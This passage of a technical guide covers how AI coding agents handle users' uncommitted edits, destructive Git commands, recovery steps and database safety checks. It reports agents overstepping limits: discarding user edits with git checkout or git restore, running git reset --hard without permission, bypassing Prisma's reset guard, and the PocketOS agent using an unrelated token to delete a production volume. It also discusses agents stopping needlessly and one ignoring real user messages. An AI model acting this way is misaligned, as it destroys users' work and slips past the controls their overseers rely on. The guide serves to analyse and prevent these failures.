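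Stopping at every unexpected change wastes time. Editors reformat files when the user saves, and a test run can leave files that the agent doesn't recognise. An agent that stops for each of these can wait overnight for an answer about a trivial change, such as a blank line in `README.md`. The early Codex prompt also describes a non-interactive mode in which the model must never ask for approval to run a command and has to work around constraints instead. It doesn't explain how the model should stop and ask when nobody is there to answer.

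OpenAI has had trouble with agents that stop too early. Its *Codex Prompting Guide* lists autonomy and persistence among the most important parts of the prompt, and advises developers to remove requests for status updates because these can make the model stop before it finishes.

Too many questions also make the answers worthless. Zhong and colleagues found that in 80 of the 290 reports they studied, users had let the agent act without approval, and they attribute this to prompts so frequent and uninformative that people stopped reading them. A better rule is for the agent to stop only if continuing would overwrite the other person's change or make its own work depend on a guess about that change. Otherwise, it can carry on and mention the change in its final message.

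### What agents do when a user's edit conflicts with the task

SWE-Touch is the most direct measurement of how agents handle another person's edits. Tan and colleagues took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and had a simulated user change the code while the agent was fixing it. The edits are deliberately wrong, so an agent can't pass the tests without dealing with them.

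Tan and colleagues ran three models on each task and placed the edits near lines that all three had changed or, if there were none, lines that all three had read. A separate agent based on GPT 5.5 wrote each edit as a small, plausible mistake that a confident developer who had misunderstood the code might make. The edits averaged 7.0 changed lines. Each edit had to leave the bug unsolved and make the benchmark's reference solution fail when the two were combined. The agent wrote 150 edits that met both conditions and 42 that left the bug unsolved but prevented Git from applying the reference solution at all. The remaining eight tasks got only a message.

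During the test, the software tracked which lines the agent read or changed. When those lines overlapped with a planned edit, the software made the edit and sent the agent a message, written by GPT-4o as the user, asking it to build on the change. This could happen up to three times per run. The messages grew firmer, and in the last one the user insisted that the agent stop reverting the code.

All nine models solved fewer tasks under these conditions. The average fall was 7.7 percentage points over three runs per model:

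| Model | Solved alone (%) | Solved with conflicting edits (%) | Change (points) | Share of tasks solved alone that it still solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 | −1.8 | 96.0 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 | 95.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 62.7 | −13.8 | 78.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 | −9.5 | 78.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2 | 70.3 | −4.8 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8 | 63.8 | −11.0 | 81.5 |
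| GLM 5.1 | 72.7 | 68.3 | −4.3 | 83.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3 | 64.3 | −6.0 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2 | 40.7 | −16.5 | 60.8 |

How well a model works alone is a poor guide to how well it works around others' edits. MiniMax M2.7, for example, ranked third without those edits and eighth with them. The two strongest models lost little on this benchmark, but on 25 longer tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 10 points and GPT 5.5 lost 8. The DeepSWE results are less precise because they come from only two runs each.

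Tan and colleagues examined the 526 runs in which a model failed a task that it had solved when working alone. In 63.3% of the runs, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with other incorrect code, and in 11.6% it had corrected only part of the affected code. The study does not report how many agents in the 63.3% saw the edit and deferred to it and how many never noticed it. Two independent GPT 5.5 calls assigned the categories, and their results matched for 93.9% of the runs.

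In one published case, GLM 5.1 appears not to have noticed the user's edit. The task was to make Django, a web framework, save a record to the correct database. The user's edit made the function containing the bug return early for every database except the default one. GLM 5.1 found the faulty line, corrected it with a one-line command and ran the tests, but it left the early return above that line, so the correction never ran in the situation the bug report described.

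Claude Opus 4.8 failed another Django task after mistaking the user's messages for text planted in command output to manipulate it and deciding to ignore them. It wrote the correct fix but left in the file three copies of the user's code, which the test software had inserted. Its own check appeared to succeed, but a `git diff` of the file would have shown all three copies.

Telling the agent about an edit did not reliably help. In a smaller experiment with four models, an edit without a message lowered scores by 1.0 to 9.5 points. Adding messages helped GLM 5.1 and made the other three slightly worse. But the messages included arguments that the edit was right, so the experiment doesn't show how a neutral notice such as "I've just changed line 40" would affect the results.

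The average score of seven models fell by only 0.1 points when the simulated user made a small change that moved the code towards the correct solution, compared with 7.2 points for the conflicting edits. This suggests that agents mostly cope with changes that don't contradict the task, which supports the narrower stopping rule.

The benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent preserves user work. It counts a run as solved if the final code passes the tests, so an agent that deletes the user's edit against the user's explicit wishes can still get full marks, while one that stops to ask gets no credit for asking. Tan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8, the top scorer, typically removed the edit with `git checkout` or `git stash` and rewrote the code. In the example repository, `git checkout -- src/invoice.py` would erase the discount along with any edit the agent objected to.

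The simulated edits also differ from real ones. They are always wrong, they always land where the agent is working, and on SWE-bench Verified the same edit returns up to three times. Real users are often right, and they answer questions. Half of the tasks come from one project, Django. GPT 5.5 had the smallest loss, but it also wrote the edits, helped choose their locations and labelled the failures. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to read much into GPT 5.5's lead. The 7.7-point figure therefore measures how agents cope with a persistently mistaken user, and is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's edits would cause a failure.

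User reports show losses that the benchmark doesn't count. Zhong and colleagues include a case in which an agent that could write freely in the project discarded the user's uncommitted work. In 68% of the harmful cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. People publish such reports when something has gone badly wrong, so these figures can't show how common the problem is. OpenAI has taken the problem seriously enough to train its models on conflicting user edits.

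### Giving the agent its own copy

Rules in a prompt work only if the model follows them. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) makes a central distinction between instructions, which are advisory, and permission rules and sandboxes, which are enforced. Giving the agent a separate working copy is closer to enforcement, because an ordinary edit there can't overwrite the file the user has open.

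Git worktrees are the usual way to keep an agent's edits separate from the user's files. OpenAI's *Worktrees* describes how the Codex app creates one for a task. The user picks a starting branch, and Codex checks out its latest commit in a separate folder outside the project, then applies any uncommitted changes from that branch. The new worktree isn't on any branch, since Git allows a branch in only one worktree at a time. When the work is ready, the user can create a branch from it or move it into the original folder with a feature called Handoff. Codex keeps the 15 most recent worktrees by default and saves a snapshot before it deletes one.

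Claude Code can also start a session in a worktree, with its `--worktree` option. With any tool that does this, it matters whether the user's uncommitted changes are copied into the worktree. Plain `git worktree add` checks out only a commit, so in the example the agent would get an `invoice.py` without the discount. It would then fix the old line, perhaps `round(price * quantity, 2)`, and leave the user with a conflict on the line they had just rewritten.

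KISS Sorcar, an open-source coding agent, deals with this by committing the user's changes inside the copy. Sen (2026), in *KISS Sorcar*, describes the steps:

1. The agent creates a new branch and a worktree for the task.
2. It copies the user's uncommitted changes into the worktree and commits them there as a baseline.
3. It does its work on top of the baseline.
4. To bring the result back, it uses `git cherry-pick`, which replays chosen commits elsewhere, on the commits after the baseline.

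Only the agent's changes reach the user's branch, and the user's half-finished work never enters the branch's history. Attribution is clear because every change after the baseline is the agent's. The merge can still produce a conflict. Sen says it stashes the user's changes and restores them afterwards, so Git replays the agent's changes onto the last committed version of each file. The agent's new rounding line replaces a line that doesn't exist in that version, so Git would report a conflict in `src/invoice.py`. The method should work well when the user and the agent change different parts of a file.

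KISS Sorcar edits the user's folder directly if there is no Git repository, the repository has no commits, or the current checkout isn't on a branch. Sen presents this fallback as a way to ensure the agent never fails because of Git, but it removes the protection when the user may be counting on it. Codex's worktrees are not on a branch by default, so running KISS Sorcar inside one would trigger the fallback. It would be safer to tell the user and ask before editing the folder directly. Sen tested the agent on Terminal Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks whose score doesn't measure whether the agent preserves user work.

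### Holding changes back in the filesystem

Zhong and colleagues put the separation below Git, in the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. Their system, YoloFS, lets the agent run in the user's own folder but holds back everything it writes. (The name comes from "YOLO mode", in which an agent runs every command without asking.)

When the agent opens a file to change it, YoloFS makes a copy and sends the writes to that copy. The agent sees the new version, while the user's file stays as it was. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews the changes and accepts or rejects them, because the agent can't accept its own changes.

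The researchers tested Claude Code with and without YoloFS on 11 small projects in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a formatter that deleted documentation. With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11. In the other three, it saw the changes but considered them normal. For example, when an installation script reset a project's `.env` file, the agent judged the change safe and expected. Because YoloFS had held the changes back, the user could still reject them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects and asked the user first in the other.

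On 112 routine file operations, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed the user's attention an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Codex also averaged 0.4, with a success rate of 100%. In a test that included building the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary filesystem, except that accepting more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

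The projects in the damage test had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a missing file easy to spot. An agent may do worse when a command changes 300 files and two of them matter. YoloFS also runs only on Linux.

YoloFS doesn't solve the problem of simultaneous edits by the user and the agent, as in `src/invoice.py`. When the user accepts the changes, YoloFS replaces each existing file with the agent's copy, and the paper describes no step that merges the two. The agent's copy dates from before 16:53, so accepting it would remove "EUR". The review compares that copy with the user's current file, so it should show the loss, but the user has to notice it. Zhong and colleagues leave merging work from several sessions to other systems.

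### What stays shared and what goes missing

A separate copy of the files can still share parts of the user's environment. Because worktrees share `.git`, an agent in one can still delete the user's branches or stashes. If both copies connect to the same database, a test that empties a table empties it for the user too. If the user's development server is already using port 3000, a second copy of the program has to use another port or it won't start. OpenAI mentions this as a reason for Handoff, since some programs can run only one instance at a time on a machine.

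Git doesn't copy ignored files into a new worktree, and OpenAI warns that Handoff leaves behind anything that matches `.gitignore`. In the example, the worktree would have no `.env`, so the program may not start. It would also have no installed packages if the project keeps them in an ignored folder, but a setup script can reinstall those. Supplying the credentials is harder. Copying `.env` puts the secrets in a second place that somebody has to clean up, and if the worktree links to the original instead, editing it there changes the user's file. Either way, the program in the worktree connects to whichever database the user has configured.

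| Where the agent works | User's uncommitted edits | Ignored files | Still shared with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's folder | Present | Present | Everything |
| Plain Git worktree | Missing | Missing | `.git`, databases, ports |
| Codex worktree | Present if the user starts from a branch that has them | Missing unless a setup script recreates them | `.git`, databases, ports |
| KISS Sorcar worktree | Present, in the baseline commit | Probably missing, since Git does the copying | `.git`, databases, ports |
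| YoloFS | Present | Present | Running databases, ports |

YoloFS holds back changes to every file, so it protects `.git` too. It can't hold back a request to a database server already running outside it.

For the rounding fix, working in the user's folder is better. The task takes minutes, the agent has to build on a line the user wrote today, and a worktree would only delay merging the two versions. A worktree makes more sense for a long task or one that touches many files, especially if the user wants to keep working in the meantime.

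### Several agents in one folder

When agents share a folder, each agent should treat the others' changes as user work, because it didn't create them. The attribution rule therefore applies unchanged, as long as each agent keeps its own log. The practical problems are harder, because agents work faster than people and don't tell each other what they are doing.

Suppose one agent fixes the rounding in `src/invoice.py` while another renames `line_total` throughout the project. If both read the file and then write it back whole, the second write erases the first agent's work. If one runs `git add -A` and commits, the commit includes the other's half-finished edit. If the tests fail because the rename is only half done, the rounding agent may start to repair code that isn't broken. And if both follow the Codex rule to stop at any unexpected change, each will stop when it notices the other's edits.

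Agents that only read can share a folder because they can't interfere with each other. Sen gives one such task, summarising several files, as a typical use for KISS Sorcar's parallel agents. Agents that write should each have their own worktree, port and test database, and should merge one at a time. KISS Sorcar locks the repository so that two tasks can't stash and merge simultaneously, but the lock can't detect that two changes contradict each other in meaning. If the rename merges first and the rounding agent's new test still calls `line_total`, Git will report no conflict and the test will fail. The tests therefore have to run again on the combined code after each merge.

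## Commands that destroy uncommitted work, and what can be recovered

An agent that has edited around the user's uncommitted changes can still erase them all with one ordinary command. Most of these commands run without a confirmation prompt. The table shows how each one affects work in the different places it can be stored. "Copy" means that the work is removed from that place but stays in a Git database for a while, and "gone" means that Git has no copy.

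| Command | Staged changes | Unstaged edits | Untracked files | Ignored files | Stashes | Commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` | Copy | Gone | Safe, unless in the way | Safe, unless in the way | Safe | Safe, or copy if the command names an older commit |
| `git restore <path>` or `git checkout -- <path>` | Safe | Gone | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| `git checkout HEAD -- <path>` | Copy | Gone | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
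| `git clean -fd` | Safe | Safe | Gone | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| `git clean -fdx` | Safe | Safe | Gone | Gone | Safe | Safe |
| `git stash drop` | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Copy | Safe |
| `git push --force` | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Copy, on the server or in a colleague's repository |
| Overwriting or deleting with `>`, `mv`, `rm` or a script | Safe | Gone | Gone | Gone | Safe | Safe |

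The last row applies only if the command doesn't touch the `.git` folder. An untracked file is "in the way" if it has the same name as a tracked file that `git reset --hard` needs to write. The untracked file is then "simply deleted", according to Git's manual. Newren, in *Documentation*, added a similar warning about forced branch switches to the manual.

In the example repository, `git reset --hard` would reduce the entries in `git status` from five to two, `notes.md` and `draft_migration.sql`. It would erase four changes, one each in `README.md` and `src/invoice.py` and two in `src/tax.py`. Git would have a copy of only one of them, the staged change to `src/tax.py`. `git restore .` would erase only the other three because, according to Git's manual, it copies from the index by default.

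A participant in the mailing-list thread *Git reset --hard with staged changes* points out that a hard reset leaves a new file in place while it is untracked, but deletes it once somebody has staged it. An agent that runs `git add -A` and then `git reset --hard` would therefore delete a new file such as `notes.md`, which the reset alone would have left in place.

For most of these jobs there is a safer command:

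| Job | Risky command | Safer command |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the agent's own edit | `git restore <path>` | `git merge-file` with the saved versions |
| Unstage a file that the agent staged | `git reset --hard` | `git restore --staged <path>` |
| Move the branch to another commit | `git reset --hard <commit>` | `git reset --keep <commit>` |
| Undo a commit that others may already have | `git reset --hard`, then a forced push | `git revert <commit>` |
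| Delete the agent's own files | `git clean -fd` | `rm -- scratch_repro.py`, using names from the creation log |
| Clear build output | `git clean -fdx` | `git clean -ndX -- build/` to preview, then `-fdX` on the same path |
| Reuse stashed changes | `git stash pop` | `git stash apply`, which keeps the entry |
| Replace a branch on the server | `git push --force` | `git push --force-with-lease=main:<commit>` |
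| Rewrite a file | `sort names.txt > names.txt` | Write a new file, check it, then rename it |

Some of these commands still need care. According to Git's manual, `git reset --keep` stops if it would have to update a file with local changes, but it also unstages whatever the user had staged. `git reset --merge` is worse because it discards changes that are fully staged. `git clean -X` deletes only ignored files, but these usually include `.env`. `git push --force-with-lease` is most reliable when the agent names the commit it expects to replace. Otherwise, Git compares the server with the last version it fetched, and an editor that fetches in the background can update that version unnoticed.

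### Why staged content often survives

A hard reset changes which objects the index lists, but it doesn't delete the copies that `git add` stored. The staged version of `src/tax.py` therefore remains until Git's housekeeping deletes it. If the user ran `git add` at three stages of the work, there may be three versions to find. These objects have no file names, so somebody has to recognise them by their content.

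Unstaged edits and untracked files never became objects, which leaves nothing in Git to search for. An agent that is about to do something risky to one file can change that by running `git hash-object -w <path>`, which stores a copy without altering the index. (It shouldn't do this with a file of credentials.)

A dropped stash survives in the same way, but possibly not for long, because the two-week limit on unreachable objects generally starts when Git writes them, not when someone drops the stash. If the user made the stash a month ago and the agent drops it today, the next housekeeping run may delete it.

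### Staging only the agent's own lines

A commit can also damage work without deleting a file from the disk. `git add -A` stages every change in the project, so in the example the agent's commit would include the user's half-finished edits, `notes.md` and `draft_migration.sql`. It also stages deletions, so if the user has temporarily moved a tracked file out of the folder, the commit removes it for everyone who pulls the branch.

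An agent can also destroy uncommitted work when asked to commit only selected files. *Composer 2 deleted pending changes*, a report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a user who had about 20 changed files and asked the agent to propose only the interface changes. The agent did so but deleted the other changes, about three quarters of the work from that conversation. Cursor replied that the request was valid and that the agent should have stashed the other changes or made a backup branch first. Cursor didn't identify the command that deleted the work.

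If the agent made all the changes in a file, `git add -- <path>` is enough. If the file also contains someone else's changes, people use `git add -p`, which offers each block of changed lines separately. An agent can stage only its own edit without an interactive prompt by turning that edit into a patch.

Suppose the discount in `src/invoice.py` is already committed, the rest of the example is unchanged, and the user asks for a commit of the fix and its test. The record folder still holds `start.py`, the file before the agent's edit, and `agent.py`, the file after it:

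```
diff -u --label a/src/invoice.py --label b/src/invoice.py \
     "$rec/start.py" "$rec/agent.py" > "$rec/fix.patch"
stage() { git apply --cached "$rec/fix.patch" && git add -- test_rounding.py; }
(
  export GIT_INDEX_FILE="$rec/commit-index"
  git read-tree HEAD && stage && git commit -m "Round invoice lines half up"
) && stage
```

`git apply --cached` changes the index but not the file on disk, so "EUR" stays uncommitted. The temporary index is needed because a plain `git commit` would also commit the user's staged change to `src/tax.py`.

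The last `stage` applies the same changes to the user's own index. Without it, that index would still have the old `invoice.py` and lack the test, so the user's next commit would silently undo the fix and delete the test. Afterwards, `git show --stat HEAD` should list exactly two files, and `git status` should show the original five entries plus the scratch script.

### A restore command and an emptied file

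In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, a user reports pasting the output of `git status` and telling the agent not to commit certain files. The agent ran `git restore` on one of them, a bibliography, and deleted several new entries, which the user couldn't recover from Git or from Cursor's history. Cursor confirmed from a screenshot that the agent had run the command, and called this a known issue.

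The agent only had to leave the files unstaged to obey the instruction. The report doesn't explain why the agent discarded the edits, but the pasted text may have contributed. The long form of `git status` prints the hint `use "git restore <file>..." to discard changes` under changed files and a similar hint with `--staged` under staged files. The `--staged` command would have kept every bibliography entry. A sandbox couldn't have prevented the loss because the bibliography was inside the project.

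The Antigravity case involved no Git command. The agent's Python script opened each file for writing before reading it, so the script's `transform` function received an empty string. If that function ends its output with a newline, the file is left with one byte, which matches what _Z11 found in many of the roughly 54 files.

Nothing here counts as an error, so the script would have finished normally. The agent had also reported a successful build, but it ran the build before the script, and a build only shows that the code works if it comes after the last edit.

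A safer version reads first, checks the result and replaces the file in a single step:

```
with open(path, newline="") as f:
    old = f.read()
new = transform(old)
if len(new) < len(old) / 2:
    raise SystemExit(f"{path} would lose more than half its text")
with open(path + ".tmp", "w", newline="") as f:
    f.write(new)
shutil.copymode(path, path + ".tmp")
os.replace(path + ".tmp", path)
```

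The limit of one half is arbitrary, but it would have stopped the script at the first file. `newline=""` preserves the line endings, which _Z11 also requests.

### The resets that Claude Code did not make

mthwsjc_ (2026), in *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo*, made a much more alarming claim on 29 March: Claude Code was discarding uncommitted work every ten minutes. The next day, Bob (2026), in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, repeated it as fact and called the evidence thorough. It did look strong:

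- Git's *reflog*, a local log of the commits a branch or the current checkout has pointed to, had more than 95 entries at exact ten-minute intervals.
- When the reporter changed a tracked file and waited, the change disappeared on schedule.
- Lock files appeared in `.git` at the moment of each reset.
- The reporter saw no separate Git process, and Claude Code seemed to be the only program using the repository.

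All of this shows that something was resetting the repository, but the last item, the only one about what was doing it, was wrong. Zhang writes in *Claude Code's Silent Git Reset* that the reporter later traced the resets to a tool he had built himself. The tool used GitPython, a library for controlling Git from Python, and was configured to work on the folder where Claude Code was running.

The reporter's check probably missed the Git process because he looked for processes every 0.1 seconds, and a Git command can finish faster than that. Bob had instead suggested that no process appeared because Claude Code contained its own Git library. Zhang likewise describes GitPython as a library that doesn't start the `git` program, but GitPython does start it to perform a reset.

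Closing Claude Code for twenty minutes would have shown that it wasn't causing the resets, because they would have continued. Nobody would have needed to analyse its compiled code. In the first denial, on 30 March, a commenter called Jarred correctly wrote that Claude Code had no code to run the reset command, but then made an unsupported guess that the user had scheduled a prompt to run it.

Blaming the wrong program leaves the real cause running. Bob recommended changes to a synchronisation feature that didn't exist, while the reporter's tool would have gone on deleting work. When files change unexpectedly, the first step is to list everything that can write to the folder, including the editor, its extensions, scheduled jobs and the user's own scripts. The agent can check its creation log for a command that changed them, and the user can stop the listed programs one at a time to find the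 cause.

The Linux tool `fatrace` can also show which program writes to a file, because it lists file accesses with the program responsible. In *Cursor keeps re-writing many files in my project for no apparent reason*, a user saw about 100 files being rewritten every five minutes and used `fatrace` to trace the writes to Cursor's main process. The output didn't show why the files were being rewritten. The post attributes the rewrites to old checkpoint data, but that explanation came from Cursor's own agent, and nobody in the thread confirmed it.

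Sometimes the editor is at fault rather than the agent. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Razumovskiy reports that all uncommitted changes disappeared from view during an agent session. Cursor suspected an internal editor operation and asked for the output of `git stash list`, since a stash's message can indicate what created it.

Although that case was a false alarm, Zhang also cites a separate report in which Claude ran `git reset --hard` without permission, after assuring the user that it was safe, and destroyed hours of work.

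### The "pre-reset" hook

Zhang first recommends installing a *hook*, a script that Git runs at a certain point. The script goes in `.git/hooks/pre-reset` and is supposed to block `git reset` when there are uncommitted changes. Zhang calls it "the most direct protection".

Git's manual lists 28 hooks, and `pre-reset` isn't one of them. Git ignores the script, so the reset goes ahead. This is worse than having no protection, because a user who relies on the hook may stop making backups. Anyone can confirm that the hook doesn't run by installing the script in a throwaway repository, changing a file and running `git reset --hard`.

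None of the listed hooks reliably prevents the loss of uncommitted work. `post-checkout` and `post-index-change` run too late to prevent it. `reference-transaction` can cancel a change to a branch, but `git reset --hard` overwrites the files before it updates the branch.

Hooks are more useful against forced pushes. A `pre-push` hook can cancel a push from the user's machine, though `--no-verify` skips it. On the server, an `update` hook can reject any push that would drop existing commits from a branch, and the agent has no option to skip that one.

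Zhang also offers a script that replaces the `git` command and blocks `reset`, `clean` and `rebase`. It would still allow the `git restore` that erased the bibliography. It also allows `git push -f`, because it checks only for the long form, `--force`.

### What to do after a loss

If the agent took a snapshot before its first edit, it should restore the missing content from that snapshot. If there is no snapshot, or the missing content is newer than the snapshot, the agent should follow the recovery order below, which starts with whatever further work could destroy.

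1. Stop writing. The agent should stop its own commands and ask the user to pause other agents, formatters and scheduled jobs. The user should leave the editor open, because a window may still show the old text and its undo history may go back further. Nobody should run `git gc`. Copying the project folder, with `.git`, to a private place protects whatever is left from mistakes during the recovery.

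2. Read `git reflog`. It finds commits that no branch contains any more, and `git branch rescue <commit>` makes one reachable again. It can't find edits that nobody committed. Cursor's advice in the Composer case included `git checkout <hash> -- .`, but this overwrites tracked files and could destroy edits that survived. Making a branch, which Cursor also suggested, is safer.

3. Run `git stash list`. An agent that seems to have deleted changes may have stashed them. `git stash apply` brings them back and keeps the entry in case something goes wrong. If the agent has dropped the stash, the transcript may hold the key. As an example from Baeldung shows, Git prints the object name when it drops an entry, and `git stash store <name>` puts that entry back on the list.

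4. Search for unreferenced objects. `git fsck --lost-found` lists them and writes the content of loose files into `.git/lost-found/other`. `grep -l` with a phrase the user remembers then finds the right file without printing its text, which matters because some of these objects may contain secrets. For stashes, Git's manual has a recipe that searches unreachable commits for the word "WIP". That word appears only in Git's automatic stash messages, so the recipe can miss a stash that the user named.

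5. Look in the editor's history. VS Code and editors based on it keep local copies of files under "Local History". This is the best hope for unstaged edits and untracked files, but the results vary. The user with the 100 rewritten files had recovered emptied files this way, while the user with the bibliography found nothing. The session transcript is another place to look, because it contains the text of any file the agent printed.

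6. Tell the user what is gone. The message should name the command that caused the loss and list what the agent recovered, from where and from what time.

Suppose the agent in the example runs `git reset --hard` at 17:04, with the discount still uncommitted. It can restore the user's edits to `README.md`, `src/tax.py` and `src/invoice.py` from the 16:42 snapshot. It can recover the staged version of `src/tax.py` without searching for it, because the starting-state record includes the object name, 18fa6d3.

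"EUR" is harder. The user added it at 16:53, after the snapshot, and at 16:56 the agent computed the file's hash without storing a copy. Only the editor is likely to have it. The report to the user might read:

```
At 17:04 I ran git reset --hard. You had not asked for this.
Restored      README.md, src/invoice.py, src/tax.py, as of 16:42
Restored      the staged version of src/tax.py
Redone        my rounding fix in src/invoice.py
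Not restored  your edit to src/invoice.py from 16:53 (totals ending in "EUR")
Try           Local History in your editor, for the version saved at 16:53
Unaffected    notes.md, draft_migration.sql, .env, your stash
```

The agent could retype "EUR", which would be reasonable for one word if it told the user. With a longer text such as `notes.md`, it shouldn't present a reconstruction as the original, because a language model can produce a convincing version of notes it has read only once, and the user may not notice what is missing until much later.

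## Databases, servers and cloud resources

The recovery steps for lost files rely on copies that Git or an editor has kept, and these usually don't exist for a database. If an agent runs a script that empties a table, `git status` prints the same output as before, and no diff shows which rows are gone.

Programs run in several *environments*, or separate installations, such as *production*, which serves real customers, and *staging*, a rehearsal copy. Environments that look separate may share a database or disk. On some hosting services, a single request deletes both a resource and its backups. A snapshot taken at the start of the task soon goes out of date because customers keep adding data.

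### Five checks before a change

Suppose the user of the invoicing program asks the agent to try `draft_migration.sql` on the development database. A *migration* is a script that changes a database's structure, and this one drops an old column from the `invoices` table. The database address in `.env` ends in `invoices_dev`.

The name is weak evidence. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, mentions a request about a single field that ended with 87 dropped tables because `.env` pointed at production. The agent should therefore identify the environment from the database itself. With PostgreSQL, a common database system, it can run:

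```
psql "service=invoices" -c "SELECT current_database(),
  (SELECT system_identifier FROM pg_control_system()),
  count(*), max(created_at) FROM invoices"
```

Suppose an agent connects to a PostgreSQL database with `service=invoices`, which refers to an entry in PostgreSQL's connection file and keeps the password out of the command. Its query finds 18,212 invoices, the newest two minutes old. The user has been editing code all afternoon, so real customers are probably using this database. The agent can also check the system identifier, a number PostgreSQL assigns when the server is set up. If two addresses return the same identifier and database name, they lead to the same data or to a direct copy of it. For a cloud resource, the agent can look up the ID in the provider's records to see which environment it belongs to.

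Next, the agent lists what depends on the resource. PostgreSQL's `pg_stat_activity` view shows which programs are connected at that moment. It misses a report that runs once a month, so the agent should also search the code and the deployment settings for the database's name.

The third check is a *dry run*, which shows what a command would do without doing it. People often run a migration inside a transaction and then roll it back, but this has risks. If the script contains its own `COMMIT`, the change is permanent. The script can also lock tables that the live program needs. PostgreSQL's row count, such as `DELETE 1`, leaves out any rows deleted automatically in linked tables.

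Rehearsing on a restored copy avoids these problems, and it covers the fourth check too, because it proves that a backup exists outside the database and can be restored:

```
pg_dump -Fc -d "service=invoices" -f "$rec/invoices.dump"
createdb invoices_rehearsal
pg_restore --no-owner -d invoices_rehearsal "$rec/invoices.dump"
psql -v ON_ERROR_STOP=1 -d invoices_rehearsal -f draft_migration.sql
```

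The last three commands use the PostgreSQL server on the user's machine unless a variable such as `PGHOST` redirects them, so the agent has to check for such variables first. The dump also contains customers' data, which the user may not want on a laptop. In that case, the agent can ask the provider to restore a backup into a new, separate database.

Finally, the agent needs approval for the exact target. A "yes" to "Shall I update the database?" doesn't tell the agent whether the user knows which database it means. A better request would be:

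```
Target     invoices_dev, 18,212 invoices
Warning    the newest invoice is 2 minutes old, so this looks like live data
Change     drops the column old_total from invoices
In use by  billing-web (6 connections), nightly-report (1)
Backup     dump from 17:20, restored; the migration ran on the copy
Question   Should I run draft_migration.sql on this live database?
```

Some tools have their own approval checks. When Prisma, a toolkit for managing databases from code, detects that an AI agent is running `prisma migrate reset --force`, it blocks the command. The agent has to explain the risk, confirm whether the database is for development or production, and get the user's consent. But the agent then sets the variable that unlocks the command, and the procedure doesn't prevent it from doing so without asking.

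### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the Cursor editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a *volume*, a storage disk, at the hosting company Railway.
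2. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with that token. Railway's API didn't ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.
4. The volume held the production database and its backups. The newest backup Crane could still restore was three months old.

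On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything, though it later recovered the data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, explains that the company keeps its own disaster backups at another site. But a backup that the customer can't see or test doesn't satisfy the fourth check.

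Looking up the volume's ID to see which service and environment used it would have stopped the agent from deleting it. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. This explanation fits the sequence of events, but it can't prove why the agent acted, because the model generated it afterward. Neither company's account makes clear whether staging shared the volume or the agent chose the wrong one.

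### Why finding a credential doesn't authorize its use

The PocketOS agent had a working token but no permission to use it. A server can use a token to check that a request comes from someone with access, but not whether the user wanted the request. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API treated the agent's call like one from a deployment script. An agent therefore has to determine whether it has permission before it sends any request, and it can't take a successful response as evidence that it did.

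Crane created the token for domains and says he didn't know it could delete volumes, so he can't have agreed to that use. The credential mismatch was another reason to stop. A failed login may be a configuration error or a deliberate limit, and the agent usually can't tell which. If it looks for a stronger credential, it bypasses the limit in either case.

Developers leave credentials in files so that software can use them, and an agent that asked before using each one would be almost useless. In the example, the invoicing program reads `.env` whenever it starts, and no user expects the agent to ask about that. But taking the database password out of `.env` to open a separate connection and delete rows is a different use of the same credential.

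A workable rule is to use a credential only if the user supplied it for the task or the project's normal commands already use it for that purpose. Otherwise, the agent should name the file containing the credential, without printing its value, and ask the user for permission to use it. This rule would have stopped the PocketOS agent at step 2. It wouldn't have helped in the next two cases, where developers had given the agents the access they used.

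### DataTalks.Club

Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes how Claude Code deleted the platform behind his DataTalks.Club courses. He was moving another website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from configuration files. Terraform keeps a *state file*, which lists the real resources it manages. Claude had advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he added the other website to the setup that already ran the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

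1. On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev let the agent run Terraform on a new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began to create everything again.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to find and delete only those.
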